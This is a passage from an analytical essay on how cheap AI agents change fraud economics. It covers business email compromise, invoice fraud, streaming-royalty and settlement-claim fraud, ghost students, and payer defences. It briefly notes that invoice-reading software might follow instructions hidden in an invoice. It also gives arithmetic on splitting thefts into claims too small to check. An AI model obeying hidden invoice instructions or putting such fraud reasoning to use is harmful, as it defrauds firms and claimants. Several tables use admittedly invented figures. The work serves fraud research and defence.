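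Scambaiting can remain useful even when conversation is almost free, because it exposes scammers' mule accounts, provided that banks close those accounts quickly and replacements are expensive. If a baiter exposes an account in 23% of conversations and each account costs $1,000 to replace, a baiting conversation costs the scammer about $229, and two or three baiters per victim are enough. If an account costs only $200, about 12 are needed. Cheaper conversation can even help baiters. When the researchers cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, the scammer stayed in conversations longer, revealed more accounts and ran out of them after 543 conversations instead of 758.

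Defenders have to keep up with the number of attempts. When the researchers spread the same baiters over eight times as many targets, the scammer got through nearly four times as many conversations before running out of accounts, and earned almost twice as much from each. But baiting is cheap too. At 4 cents per conversation and a 23% success rate, exposing one account costs about 17 cents. The baiters also have to get onto the scammer's list of targets, which is easier when the scammer uses harvested email addresses than when the scam is aimed at a known firm's accounts department.

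Unlike postage or registration, this costs honest senders nothing. The burden falls on people whose accounts a bank freezes by mistake. A scammer who suspects they are talking to a baiter could give an innocent person's account number, so if a bank closed accounts after a single report, scammers could get innocent people's accounts closed.

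## What do business email compromise and invoice fraud show so far?

Business email compromise (BEC) is a good place to check whether cheap agents are making low-yield fraud profitable. It takes research and conversation, which an agent can now do for a few cents, and the FBI counts complaints about it every year. However, much of what the FBI counts as BEC isn't low-yield.

### Four ways to misdirect a payment

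In the simplest form of business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive and tells an employee to pay someone. The first email takes only a name and an address for each firm, so the fraudster can write to thousands of firms and leave nearly all the work until somebody replies.

Hijacking a supplier's email thread takes much more work. The fraudster breaks into a mailbox at the supplier or the customer, reads the correspondence until a large payment falls due, and then sends new bank details to the payer, who owes the money and expects the message. Today's Conveyancer, a news site for British property lawyers, describes criminals who intercept emails or break into an email account, then pose as a home buyer's solicitor and say the firm's bank details have changed. In March 2025, according to the FBI, an elderly home buyer in Missouri received a compromised email from the company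 handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to what turned out to be a mule account.

A fraudster who knows a company's suppliers can also pose as one of them without breaking into anything, by emailing new bank details from a lookalike address. The company may well owe that supplier money, but the fraudster has to guess when payment is due.

An invented invoice bills a firm for something nobody ordered. The fraudster doesn't need to know anything about the firm's real suppliers, and relies on a clerk who pays without checking or, increasingly, on software that reads invoices and might follow instructions hidden in one.

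Public data on how often each form of fraud succeeds is hard to find, so the rates and sums below are invented. Only the order of the rows is meant to be accurate.

| Form | Work before the first message | Conversion rate | Payment | Expected takings per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked thread | Break in, read the mail, wait | 1 in 20 | $120,000 | $6,000 |
| Changed bank details | Find out who supplies whom | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 |
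| Fake executive | Find a name and an address | 1 in 50,000 | $50,000 | $1 |
| Invented invoice, sent in bulk | Find an address | 1 in 1,000,000 | $50,000 | $0.05 |

In classic BEC, a fraudster who expects $6,000 per attempt will make the attempt whether the labour costs $500 or 50 cents. Rimasauskas took more than $120 million from two companies, and cheaper writing would have made almost no difference to his profit. The invented invoices at the bottom of the table, by contrast, make money only if an attempt costs less than 5 cents.

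Agents could still make thread hijacking profitable against small suppliers, such as plumbers. Suppose a working mailbox login costs $10, a person spends five hours at $20 an hour reading the mail, and one mailbox in 20 leads to a payment. The fraudster then has to gain $2,200 from each success to break even. If a model reads the mail for $1 instead, that falls to $220. Carlini and colleagues' search of the Enron archive cost less than $1 per employee.

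### What the FBI counted

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 |

BEC losses rose only 3% in two years, probably less than inflation. Losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI rose 67% over the same period, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion, so BEC's share fell from 24% to 15%.

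The rise in complaints and the fall in the average loss are consistent with fraudsters moving to smaller targets. The FBI received 3,279 more complaints in 2025 than in 2023 and recorded $100 million more in losses, which is only about $30,000 per extra complaint. But this figure depends heavily on the starting year, and measured from 2024 it is $83,000. The average could also have fallen because the largest frauds got smaller, or because more people reported small ones.

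Part of the rise may come from fraud against private individuals rather than firms. Complainants aged 60 and over accounted for $183 million of the $276 million increase in BEC losses in 2025. Some filed on behalf of a business, but others were individuals, like the home buyer in Missouri.

Growth in fraud is not by itself a sign of AI. Total losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022.

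The FBI also publishes figures on stolen money it helped freeze, which are relevant to G, the fraudster's net gain. In 2025 its recovery team asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze 58% of the money. The frozen money included the Missouri buyer's $1.3 million. The owner of the mule account was also a victim. An overpayment scammer had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money.

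These incidents averaged just under $300,000, more than twice the average BEC loss, though they include other kinds of fraud. Small thefts are probably less likely to get this treatment, so fraudsters would keep a larger share of them. That would give fraudsters a reason to steal less from each victim, although the shortage of mule accounts favours large payments.

### 135 complaints that mention AI

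For 2025, the FBI marked complaints as AI-related for the first time. It marked 22,364 complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Only 135 of these were classified as BEC, with losses of $30.3 million. That is about 0.5% of BEC complaints and 1% of BEC losses.

These numbers are very weak evidence of how much BEC involves AI. The FBI applies the label when a complaint mentions AI, and a clerk who has paid a false invoice usually can't tell whether a person or AI wrote the email. A cloned voice or a fake video call is easier to recognise afterwards. This may be why the 135 complaints averaged $224,000, well above the BEC average, since fraudsters are more likely to fake a voice when the sum is large.

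The label can also include frauds that did not use AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, and many of these scams promise profits from AI. Someone who lost money to a fake AI trading fund would presumably mention AI when reporting the loss, even if a person wrote every message. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for losses to fraud that uses AI.

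The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

About 8,900 of the AI-related complaints are also not listed under any type of crime, so some of them could be BEC. The label is new, so there are no earlier figures to compare.

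### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

Another way to measure AI's effect is to compare fraudsters who use it with those who don't. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) appears to make this comparison, and estimates that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than fraud without it. The accompanying press release (INTERPOL, 2026) gives the same figure without calling it an estimate.

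A footnote attributes INTERPOL's figure to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Jacqueline Burns Koven, who heads its work on cyber threats, explained the comparison to a US Senate committee in January (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). Chainalysis looked at which scams had sent cryptocurrency to sellers of AI tools, including face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Many of these sellers are Chinese vendors on the messaging service Telegram. Scams with a visible payment to such a seller took $3.2 million each on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without one.

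This is a ratio of revenue, not profit. Chainalysis didn't deduct what the scammers spent on staff, tools or laundering.

The Chainalysis comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the size of the operation. Suppose large operations take $5 million each and small ones $400,000, and AI makes no difference to either. If 60% of the operations that buy AI tools are large, and only 7% of the others are, the average is $3.16 million for those that buy AI tools and $722,000 for the rest, which is almost exactly what Chainalysis found.

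Other figures in the same testimony make this explanation more plausible. Scams that use ready-made phishing kits took 688 times as much as regular scams, and scams that buy social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. These gaps probably arise because big operations buy more kits, accounts and AI tools than small ones do, since a phishing kit is unlikely to multiply a given scammer's income by 688.

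The scams with AI links also received nine times as many transfers a day (35.1 against 3.89) and had nine times the median daily revenue, so they seem to have received many more payments of about the same size. Burns Koven takes the extra transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once. That could be right, and cheap conversation should have that effect, but a larger staff would too.

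One flaw works in the opposite direction and would hide some of any real difference between the groups. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where Chainalysis can't see the purchases, so these scammers are counted in the group without AI.

The data cover scams that take cryptocurrency, such as fake investments, but not invoice fraud in which a clerk pays by bank transfer. INTERPOL says BEC was the type of fraud most often reported to it, but those reports come from its operations and from countries asking for help with investigations, so they probably overrepresent large thefts that cross borders.

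INTERPOL also describes AI agents that can carry out whole fraud schemes on their own. The steps it lists are those of extortion by hacking: breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and working out how large a ransom to demand. This shows that an agent can do long criminal tasks, but the economics of ransom are very different from those of a $50 fee or a false invoice.

### British invoice fraud has halved

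There is no reliable way to tell which frauds used AI, but the totals can still be checked for a rise. In Britain, invoice fraud has fallen. The trade body for British banks reports it as "invoice and mandate scams", which cover false invoices and changed bank details. Its members recorded 4,721 cases in 2020 and 2,305 in 2025, according to Today's Conveyancer. Losses in 2025 came to £41.3 million, or about £18,000 per case.

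Losses to scammers posing as executives also fell to a record low. UK Finance (2026), the trade body, credits the industry's investment in prevention. It has an interest in saying so, but banks did introduce better checks in these years. Another obvious explanation, that fraudsters lost interest, doesn't fit the rest of the data, because losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams all reached records in 2025, rising 35% to a combined £437 million (Payment Expert, 2026). Between 2020 and 2025, scams that redirect a payment fell from more than half to less than a quarter of the losses from transfers that victims made themselves.

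Successful invoice fraud in Britain fell by half between 2020 and 2025, even as language models became far cheaper and more capable. Fraudsters may have made more attempts as each one became cheaper, but if so, the share that succeeded fell enough to more than offset the increase.

Ireland's figures don't show frauds getting smaller either. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) covers all kinds of payment, including card fraud. The value of fraud rose by 27%, but the number of fraudulent payments hardly changed, so the average fraudulent payment grew by about a quarter.

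Open Banking (2026) reports figures closer to what a shift to small frauds would produce. For British payments that customers start through apps connected to their bank accounts, fraud cases became more frequent in early 2026 while the average loss fell to £676. But the figures cover only one quarter, and businesses had much lower fraud rates than consumers. Banks also said that fraud was growing roughly in line with the number of such payments, so growth in payments could explain the increase without a new kind of fraudster.

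### One answer can add $3 billion

All these series count only what people report. A firm may choose not to report a small loss, and some never find out that they paid a false invoice. Low-yield frauds are probably the most underreported, because filing a complaint takes the same effort for $300 as for $300,000.

Surveys can reach people who never complained, but Florêncio and Herley point out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that a few victims suffer most of the losses, so a sample that represents the population well can still represent the losses badly. Researchers also rarely check the answers, and Florêncio and Herley found that one or two responses often supplied more than half of a survey's total estimate.

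Suppose a survey asks 2,000 of a country's 6 million firms how much they lost to invoice fraud. Each response represents 3,000 firms. If one surveyed firm lost $1 million, or mistakenly reports that it did, the national estimate rises by $3 billion, about as much as all the BEC losses reported to the FBI in 2025. If the survey misses that firm, the estimate is $3 billion lower. Mistakes don't cancel out either, because a firm can overstate its losses by a million dollars but can't report a loss below zero.

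Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022) surveyed 11,953 Americans for *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* because official reports were known to miss a lot of cybercrime. However, they asked about consumers, not the accounts departments that pay false invoices.

Official totals can be just as lopsided. *FraudTrack 2026* (2026), from the accountancy firm BDO, put reported fraud and economic crime in Britain at £5.5 billion in 2025. The total was that high largely because of a few exceptionally large cases, and money laundering made up £4.9 billion of it. Thousands of new £500 frauds would hardly change that total.

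### A million invoices, and perhaps one payment

The fake ServiceNow invoices sent in August 2026 come closest to large-scale, low-yield invoice fraud. Microsoft counted more than a million of these emails in three days. Each asked for nearly $50,000, and 88% went to users in the United States.

The evidence of AI is in the code behind the emails, which recipients don't normally see, so it wouldn't have helped a victim fill in a complaint form. Long comments explained what each part of the template did, sections were labeled in capital letters, and the construction was highly uniform. Microsoft also mentions long dashes and banners made of equals signs, but these are weaker evidence because human programmers use both.

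The emails contained errors. At least one subject line, as Microsoft quotes it, misspelled "payment". In the invented correspondence, the chief executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice to accounts payable without copying him, yet the invoice then arrived from him. The "forwarded" messages also lacked the headers that real forwarded messages have.

Even if a model wrote the whole template, the fraudster saved only on the fixed cost, F. Most of the story and even the invoice identifiers stayed much the same from one target to the next. Microsoft reports no evidence that an agent lowered c by researching each firm or answering clerks who wrote back.

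It also doesn't say whether anybody paid. Its filters caught some of the emails as spam and removed others after delivery, so it's unclear how many people saw one. It's also unknown how many replies the emails got, or who answered those replies.

An individually researched attempt by an agent costs about 5 cents, so a million would cost about $50,000, and one paid invoice for that amount would cover them all. Template emails cost perhaps a twentieth of a cent each, or $500 per million, so the same payment would cover a hundred such campaigns. If each of the million attempts took $20 of labour, the fraudster would need 400 firms to pay.

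If mules and launderers take 40%, the fraudster keeps $30,000 of each payment. A campaign of one million emails, at 5 cents each, would cost $50,000 and need two payments to make a profit. With two payments, or one success per 500,000 emails, it would earn $10,000 before fixed costs.

Campaigns like this would not be visible in official statistics. If a hundred of them in one year sent 100 million emails in total and collected two payments each, the FBI would receive 200 more BEC complaints and record $10 million more in losses, assuming every victim complained. That is less than 1% of the year's BEC complaints and about 0.3% of the losses, far smaller than the usual year-to-year change. Low-yield invoice fraud could therefore already be profitable without visibly changing the loss figures, though the August fraudster may also have earned nothing.

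### What would show a shift to small frauds?

Attempts should grow faster than successes, since cheaper attempts make less promising targets worth approaching. Microsoft's counts don't clearly show that yet. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft detected more than 3.5 million BEC attacks in January 2026, more than 3 million in February and more than 4 million in March. The figure for June was 3.9 million.

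Counts of attempts also change for reasons unrelated to cost. In March Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that helps criminals steal logins. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) shows that phishing messages linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June. To be useful as evidence about agents, a count would have to cover several years and separate fixed templates from messages written for one recipient.

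Data on losses would be more informative if agencies published the whole distribution. For BEC, the FBI reports total losses and the number of complaints, so readers can calculate only an average. If 200 firms lose $1,000 each and one city loses $6 million, the average is about $31,000 and the median is $1,000. A falling median, together with a rising number of losses under $5,000, would be good evidence that fraudsters had moved to smaller targets. Banks could add the payments they blocked, which also show whom fraudsters thought worth approaching.

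Comparing frauds that need a conversation with frauds that don't could help link the change to agents. If agents are responsible, fake-executive and changed-bank-details frauds should grow faster than frauds that use a single fixed message, especially against small firms and in languages that few fraudsters speak. A general rise in fraud would affect both groups. Researchers who pose as victims could also test whether one sender answers hundreds of people at once, at any hour, with replies that fit each conversation.

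The best evidence would be a fraudster's own records. Leaked accounts showed what the pill sellers of 2010 earned and spent, and similar records from an invoice fraudster could list the firms approached, the replies, the payments and the computing costs. Researchers could calculate p, c and G directly from one such set of records, which they can't do from complaint counts.

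## Which other frauds depend on small sums and many attempts?

An invoice fraudster has to convince a clerk, but other fraudsters target processes that pay anyone whose paperwork looks right, such as royalty counts, compensation claims and student aid applications. These fraudsters rarely have to talk to anybody, so ordinary software could do much of their work before language models existed. Each play, claim or application is one attempt, and it succeeds when the institution pays.

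### Half a cent per play

Music streaming services set aside part of their revenue for royalties and divide it according to how often people play each song. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, set up fake listeners to play songs he owned. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes an email that Smith sent himself in October 2017. His 1,040 bot accounts could each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, he expected 661,440 plays a day to earn $1.2 million a year.

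Pill spam hardly ever made a sale, but each sale was worth about $49 to the spammer, whereas Smith's plays usually earned a very small amount. In February 2024 he boasted of 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is 0.3 cents per play. Between about 2020 and 2023 he put $1.3 million onto debit cards to pay for the accounts, which is about 0.03 cents per play, or a tenth of what each play earned. This estimate is rough because the periods don't match exactly, and it leaves out what Smith paid for cloud computers and for people to sign up the accounts by hand.

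Smith's main difficulty was a shortage of songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. Spreading 661,440 daily plays over 100,000 songs instead of 100 cuts each song's daily plays from about 6,600 to fewer than seven. From 2018 an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, which made the plays generated by his simple scripts harder to notice. Under a 2019 contract, he paid the company 15% of the revenue or $2,000 a month, whichever was greater.

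A music distributor warned Smith about suspicious plays in March 2018, and a streaming service accused him of fraud a year later. He denied everything and carried on until 2024. His bots made 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026, and in October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. Smith also agreed to return $8 million. His was the first such conviction in the United States, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

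The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, but Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. It pays no royalties on plays it detects as fake. Uploading AI-generated music isn't fraud in itself, and these figures don't quite show that people upload the tracks mainly to commit fraud, as Deezer, which also sells its detection software, concludes. A few fraudsters with bots could produce most of the plays, while most uploaders want real listeners but don't find them.

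### Forty-eight dollars per claim

Companies that settle class actions often pay into a fund from which their customers can claim a share. Administrators have generally accepted small claims without proof of purchase. The Ontario Bar Association sums up the reasoning for this as "why bother committing fraud for $5?" but says software can now file tens or hundreds of thousands of $5 claims.

In July 2026 prosecutors charged Phillip Digennaro, of Greece, New York, with doing something similar largely by hand. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Greece man arrested, charged with stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars*, he received 27,052 payments from about 107 settlements in four years, averaging $48 and totaling $1.3 million. The charges are unproven, but Insurance Journal's *After Losing Job and Crypto, Man Falsely Claimed $1.3M* (2026) reports that he admitted many of the facts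 to federal agents. He said he had paid somebody in Colombia $600 a month to file the claims.

If Digennaro paid that wage for all four years, he spent $28,800, or just over $1 per successful claim. An AI agent could therefore have saved him only about 2% of his takings. Collecting the money was probably more trouble. He allegedly used more than 480 bank accounts, which received an average of 56 payments each. This arrangement also exposed the money to seizure, and the authorities took about $1.2 million from accounts he controlled.

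Bots have filed false claims on a much larger scale. At a 2024 conference, Cameron Azari of Epiq, a company that administers settlements, described a typical pattern of a dozen claims in the first week, 70,000 in the second and 350,000 in the third, according to JD Supra. Digital Disbursements, a payment company, counted 422,000 suspicious claims in 2021 and more than 80 million in 2023, according to Mondaq. It handled four times as many settlements in 2023 as in 2021, so the number of suspicious claims per settlement rose about 47-fold. Bots don't need a language model to fill in a web form, and these figures don't show how many used one.

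Levine (2026), in *Evenflo Settlement Payments*, reports that Epiq received 733,298 claims on a $3.5 million settlement over Evenflo's children's car seats and approved 75,785. Epiq rejected 657,513 online claims from people who had not been sent a notice, because the claims showed significant signs of fraud. Some of these people may have been honest customers.

Levine guesses that $2.5–3 million would be left after fees, an average of $33–40 for each approved claimant. If Epiq had approved every claim, the average would have been about $4, and most of the fund would have gone to the claims it suspected. Because the fund has a fixed size, Evenflo would have paid the same amount and the genuine customers would have lost the money.

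False claims can be profitable even when most are rejected. If three in 100 succeed and each of those pays $35, the average claim earns $1.05. If filing a claim costs 2 cents, the average profit is $1.03.

Volume alone doesn't make a claim fraudulent. *Addressing the Challenges Created by Bulk Filers in Modern Class Action Administration* (Lewis, 2026) describes law firms, online platforms and automated tools that submit claims in large batches. A batch isn't fraudulent if the people named in it are real customers who agreed to the filing, though it may be a nuisance to the administrator.

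### Students who don't exist

A "ghost student" is a fake or stolen identity that a fraudster enrols at a college to collect financial aid. Colleges in California reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments, according to Fortune (2025). ABC7 News' *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* reports that the state's community colleges put that year's losses to aid fraud at about $13 million. That works out to about $11 per application.

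Each success can be worth far more. Fortune describes a case in which scammers collected about $9,000 in a California woman's name. If every success paid that much, about one application in 830 succeeded. The fraud would have lost money on average at $20 of labour per application, but would have been very profitable at a few cents. This estimate is rough because some of the suspected fakes may have been genuine, and some fake students may have wanted only a college email address.

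Language models seem more useful for ghost-student fraud than in the other two cases. A ghost student may have to pass as a real one until the aid arrives, and Fortune describes chatbots that join online classes and stay just long enough to get the money. Slashdot's *Thousands of 'Ghost Students' Use AI to Steal Millions In Student Loans* (2026) reports allegations that scammers used AI to complete coursework, which a form-filling script can't do.

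Fraudulent college applications predate capable agents. California's community colleges suspected about 20% of applicants of being fraudulent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 34% in spring 2025, according to LAist. Online teaching and weak identity checks had already made the fraud possible.

In October 2026 the Justice Department charged five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey over apparently separate schemes that allegedly sought a total of $2.9 million in student aid, according to *Federal Prosecutors Charge Five in Alleged $2.9 Million Student Aid Fraud Schemes* (2026). KFYI's *DOJ’s ‘Operation Ghostbusters’ Takes Aim At Massive Student Aid Scam* (2026) reports that the wider investigation found more than 830,000 fake student accounts. The $2.9 million covers only the charged schemes, so dividing it by the number of accounts would not give the average amount sought per account.

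The U.S. Department of Education (2025) said it had prevented $1 billion of aid fraud in 2025, after finding that nearly $90 million had gone to fraudsters. The $1 billion is an estimate of attempted theft, and colleges might have stopped some of it anyway. *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (Echelman, 2026) reports that fewer scammers now get past the colleges' checks.

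### Refund claims and worthless bug reports

The same reasoning applies to refund fraud. A shop may refund a $30 lamp without asking for it back, because return postage and inspection would cost too much. A customer who sends an AI-generated photo of a broken lamp can then get the money and keep an intact one. This is harder to repeat than a false settlement claim, because each refund requires a purchase and a shop can notice an account that repeatedly reports damage.

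Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Someone can have a model write thousands of reports and submit them without checking whether the flaws exist. This is closer to spam than to fraud, unless the sender knows that a flaw is invented.

Sending these reports can still be profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report costs 5 cents to send, one in 5,000 earns a reward, and the reward is $500. The sender spends $250 to gain $500. If each report takes ten minutes to read, reading all 5,000 takes the companies 833 hours, worth about $29,000 at the average American wage. They lose $58 worth of time for each dollar of reward, not far from the estimated ratio for spam.

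### Why small sums go unchecked

A fraud that takes little from each victim can escape notice even if every victim would object to it. If Smith's $8 million came out of the royalties of a million musicians (an invented number), each lost about $8 over seven years. The loss to any one artist may well have been trivial, and no royalty statement would have shown it. Smith's lawyers argued that his fraud hadn't really affected any artists, which prosecutors disputed.

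Institutions have a similar problem when they check claims. Suppose a check costs $20 of staff time and always gives the right answer. Checking a claim saves money only if the claim is worth more than $20 divided by the share of claims that are fake.

| Share of claims that are fake | Smallest claim worth a $20 check |
|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 |
| 10% | $200 |
| 50% | $40 |
| 90% | $22 |

If 10% of claims are fake, a fraudster who wants $10,000 can avoid the check by making 286 claims of $35. At $20 of labour per claim, this would cost $5,720, more than half the takings, but at 2 cents per claim it would cost only $5.72. Cheap attempts therefore let fraudsters split a large theft into claims too small to be worth checking.

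This protection weakens as more fraudsters use it. If fake claims rise from 10% to 90% of the total, checking a $35 claim starts to save more than it costs. Something similar happened with student aid. The Education Department says the government once required fewer than 1% of students to verify their identity. Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026) reports that high-risk applicants have had to show identification and pass a live camera check since April 2026.

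Stealing in small amounts gives a thief little protection under American criminal law. The federal wire fraud statute sets no minimum loss. Theft of government money is a felony only above $1,000, but the statute combines the amounts from all counts in a case. Together, 27,052 payments of $48 make a $1.3 million fraud, but each administrator sees only a few small claims until investigators connect the payments.

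Prosecutors and police can decide which losses are too small to pursue, and they have good reason not to publish the figure, since fraudsters could stay just below it. The alleged or admitted total was $2.9 million in the student-aid schemes, split among several defendants, and ranged from $1.3 million to $8 million in the other cases. These cases don't show whether anyone would investigate a fraudster who stopped at $20,000. In Smith's case, an industry group told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encourages streaming fraud.

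### Who becomes worth approaching?

Cheap attempts should also put people with little money at risk of fraud. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20 in labour, a fraudster needs at least $20,000 from each success to break even, which rules out most households and many small firms. At the earlier estimate of 5.4 cents per agent attempt, $54 is enough. A plumber with a $900 supplier bill or a family with $300 in savings then becomes worth approaching. Speakers of less common languages, such as Icelandic, do too.

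This is an inference from the arithmetic, and there is still little evidence for it. Workers in scam compounds use ChatGPT to translate their messages, so language is less of an obstacle, but that doesn't mean fraudsters have moved to smaller countries. The average reported loss to business email compromise has fallen since 2023, but there are several other explanations.

Harm to some ordinary people is better documented. Fortune reports that fake students fill classes that real students need to graduate. People whose identities the scammers used can spend months getting the loans cancelled. The scammers never had to approach these people or judge how much money they had, because the aid programme supplied the money.

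Taking $54 directly from a person is harder in one respect than taking it from a settlement fund. Small frauds need accounts that stay open through dozens of payments. Digennaro's accounts could stay open because the settlement funds paying into them believed they owed the money. A family that loses $54, by contrast, may notice within days and complain to its bank.

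## What can the payer do?

A firm can stop many false payments with checks that accountants used long before AI. Most of these checks don't rely on a clerk noticing that an email looks odd, so they still work when an AI agent writes the email well.

### Checking the invoice and the account

In three-way matching, a clerk compares each invoice with the firm's own purchase order and with a record that the goods arrived. An invented invoice fails because nobody at the firm ordered anything. But a fraudster who hijacks a supplier's email thread can send a genuine invoice with a different bank account, and it will still match the order and the delivery record. Firms also tend to exempt rent, legal fees, subscriptions and small purchases from matching, because these often have no purchase order. A fraudster can bill for one of those instead, as the sender of the fake ServiceNow invoices did.

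Before entering a supplier's new bank details, the firm can confirm them with a call-back, phoning the supplier on a number already on file and never on one from the email or invoice. This works even if the fraudster controls the supplier's mailbox. It doesn't help with a new supplier, for whom the firm has no earlier number, or if the fraudster persuaded the firm to update the phone number before asking to change the account.

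*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, which Frontier Economics (2026) wrote for the UK's payments regulator, describes a related measure in consumer banking, an app that shows customers whether their bank is really calling them. Reports of scammers posing as that bank fell by more than 70%. The bank introduced new detection rules at the same time, so the app may account for only part of the drop.

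Requiring two approvers makes it harder for someone posing as the chief executive to rush one employee into paying. If each approver independently misses one false payment in ten, both miss only one in 100, but the firm still misses one in ten if the second approves whatever the first has approved. Two people who look at the same forged invoice are also likely to make the same mistake, so the second approver should check something else, such as whether anyone made the call-back.

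Trust in the apparent sender is a common weakness. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 750 American finance workers in which 49% said they had approved, or almost approved, an unusual request without further checks because it seemed to come from a trusted source. Yooz, which sells invoice-processing software, ran the survey. The 49% may include people who almost approved a request but were stopped by their firm's controls.

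A firm can also hold the first payment to any new account for a day or two. This gives a rushed clerk time to think and a colleague time to ask about the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for longer when they suspect fraud. But a delay helps only if someone learns of the problem in the meantime, and a supplier who expects to be paid in 30 days won't ask about the money for a month. The delay works better if the firm also notifies the supplier of the account change by phone or post, because a fraudster with access to the supplier's email can delete an emailed notice.

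### Is a phone call worth $10?

Suppose a firm handles 500 changes of bank details a year and spends 15 minutes on a call-back for each. At $40 an hour, each call costs $10 and the year's calls cost $5,000. The firm breaks even if the calls stop one $50,000 loss every ten years, or one per 5,000 changes. A small firm with 20 changes a year spends only $200, so it breaks even if the calls stop one such loss in 250 years.

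The Yooz survey gives a rough idea of how often large losses happen. Among organisations that knew of an attempted payment fraud in the past two years, 28% lost money, and 39% of those incidents cost at least $50,000. If each organisation that lost money did so once, about 11% of the whole group lost $50,000 or more in two years, which is one large loss per firm every 18 years. Over 18 years, the firm with 500 changes would spend about $90,000 on calls. That is still less than the $123,000 average for business email compromise (BEC) losses reported to the FBI, but the gap is much smaller than in the first calculation, and some of the losses would have come from frauds that a call-back doesn't stop. The calls are clearly worthwhile for a small firm and probably worthwhile for a large one.

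Cheap agents could make it more expensive for a firm to confirm changes to suppliers' details by phone. If fraudsters sent the firm 5,000 convincing change requests a year at 2 cents each, they would spend $100 and the firm would spend $50,000 phoning suppliers. The firm would need a cheaper first step, such as accepting requests only through a supplier's existing login and phoning only about those.

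### Does the name match the account?

With payee verification, banks do part of the payer's checking. When a payer enters a name and account number, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the two match. The payer then sees a match, a close match, no match, or a message that the check isn't available, and can usually pay whatever the result.

The UK's version, Confirmation of Payee, began with the largest banks. The Payment Systems Regulator says that more than 320 organisations now offer it and complete over 2 million checks a day, and that it covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers. That figure excludes Bacs, another system that many firms use to pay their suppliers.

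Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a free check that the payee's name matches the account before an instant or ordinary euro transfer. Businesses can opt out when they submit many payments as a batch, which is how accounts departments often pay suppliers. The United States has no equivalent nationwide requirement. Some banks and payment companies there sell account checks, but a bank receiving a business wire transfer can generally rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the account belongs to someone other than the named payee.

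A name check should catch a mule account in a stranger's name, but not one opened in the supplier's name, like those Rimasauskas used. It also can't stop what Payment Expert calls "malicious payee" scams, in which the victim intends to pay the person named on the account, who then disappears with the money. An invented invoice from a company the fraudster has registered would pass the check for the same reason.

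False positives weaken the check too. Suppose 5% of honest suppliers trade under a name that differs from the one on their account, and one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. A clerk will see about 500 false warnings for each real fraud flagged, and may stop reading them.

Today's Conveyancer reported that British invoice fraud halved. That is consistent with payee verification working, especially since losses rose in purchase, investment and romance scams, where the account name usually matches the name the payer enters.

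That contrast is decent evidence, but it can't isolate the effect of the name check. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) also credits customer education, and banks have had to reimburse most consumer victims since October 2024, which gave them a stronger reason to stop payments of every kind.

### Why stopping 99% may not be enough

Controls can protect a firm very well without making the fraud unprofitable. If an attempt costs 2 cents and a success brings in $50,000, about the sum on the August 2026 invoices, the fraudster breaks even at one success in 2.5 million attempts.

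Suppose one attempt in 10,000 would succeed if no firm had any controls. The table shows what a million attempts earn as every firm improves its controls.

| Share of successful frauds that controls stop | Payments | Takings | Profit at 2 cents per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $5,000,000 | $4,980,000 |
| 90% | 10 | $500,000 | $480,000 |
| 99% | 1 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 99.6% | 0.4 | $20,000 | $0 |
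| 99.9% | 0.1 | $5,000 | −$15,000 |

If controls stop 99% of attempts, firms lose a hundredth of what they would have lost without them, but the fraudster still has a reason to send another million emails. If each attempt had required $20 of labour, the campaign would have lost money even against firms with no controls.

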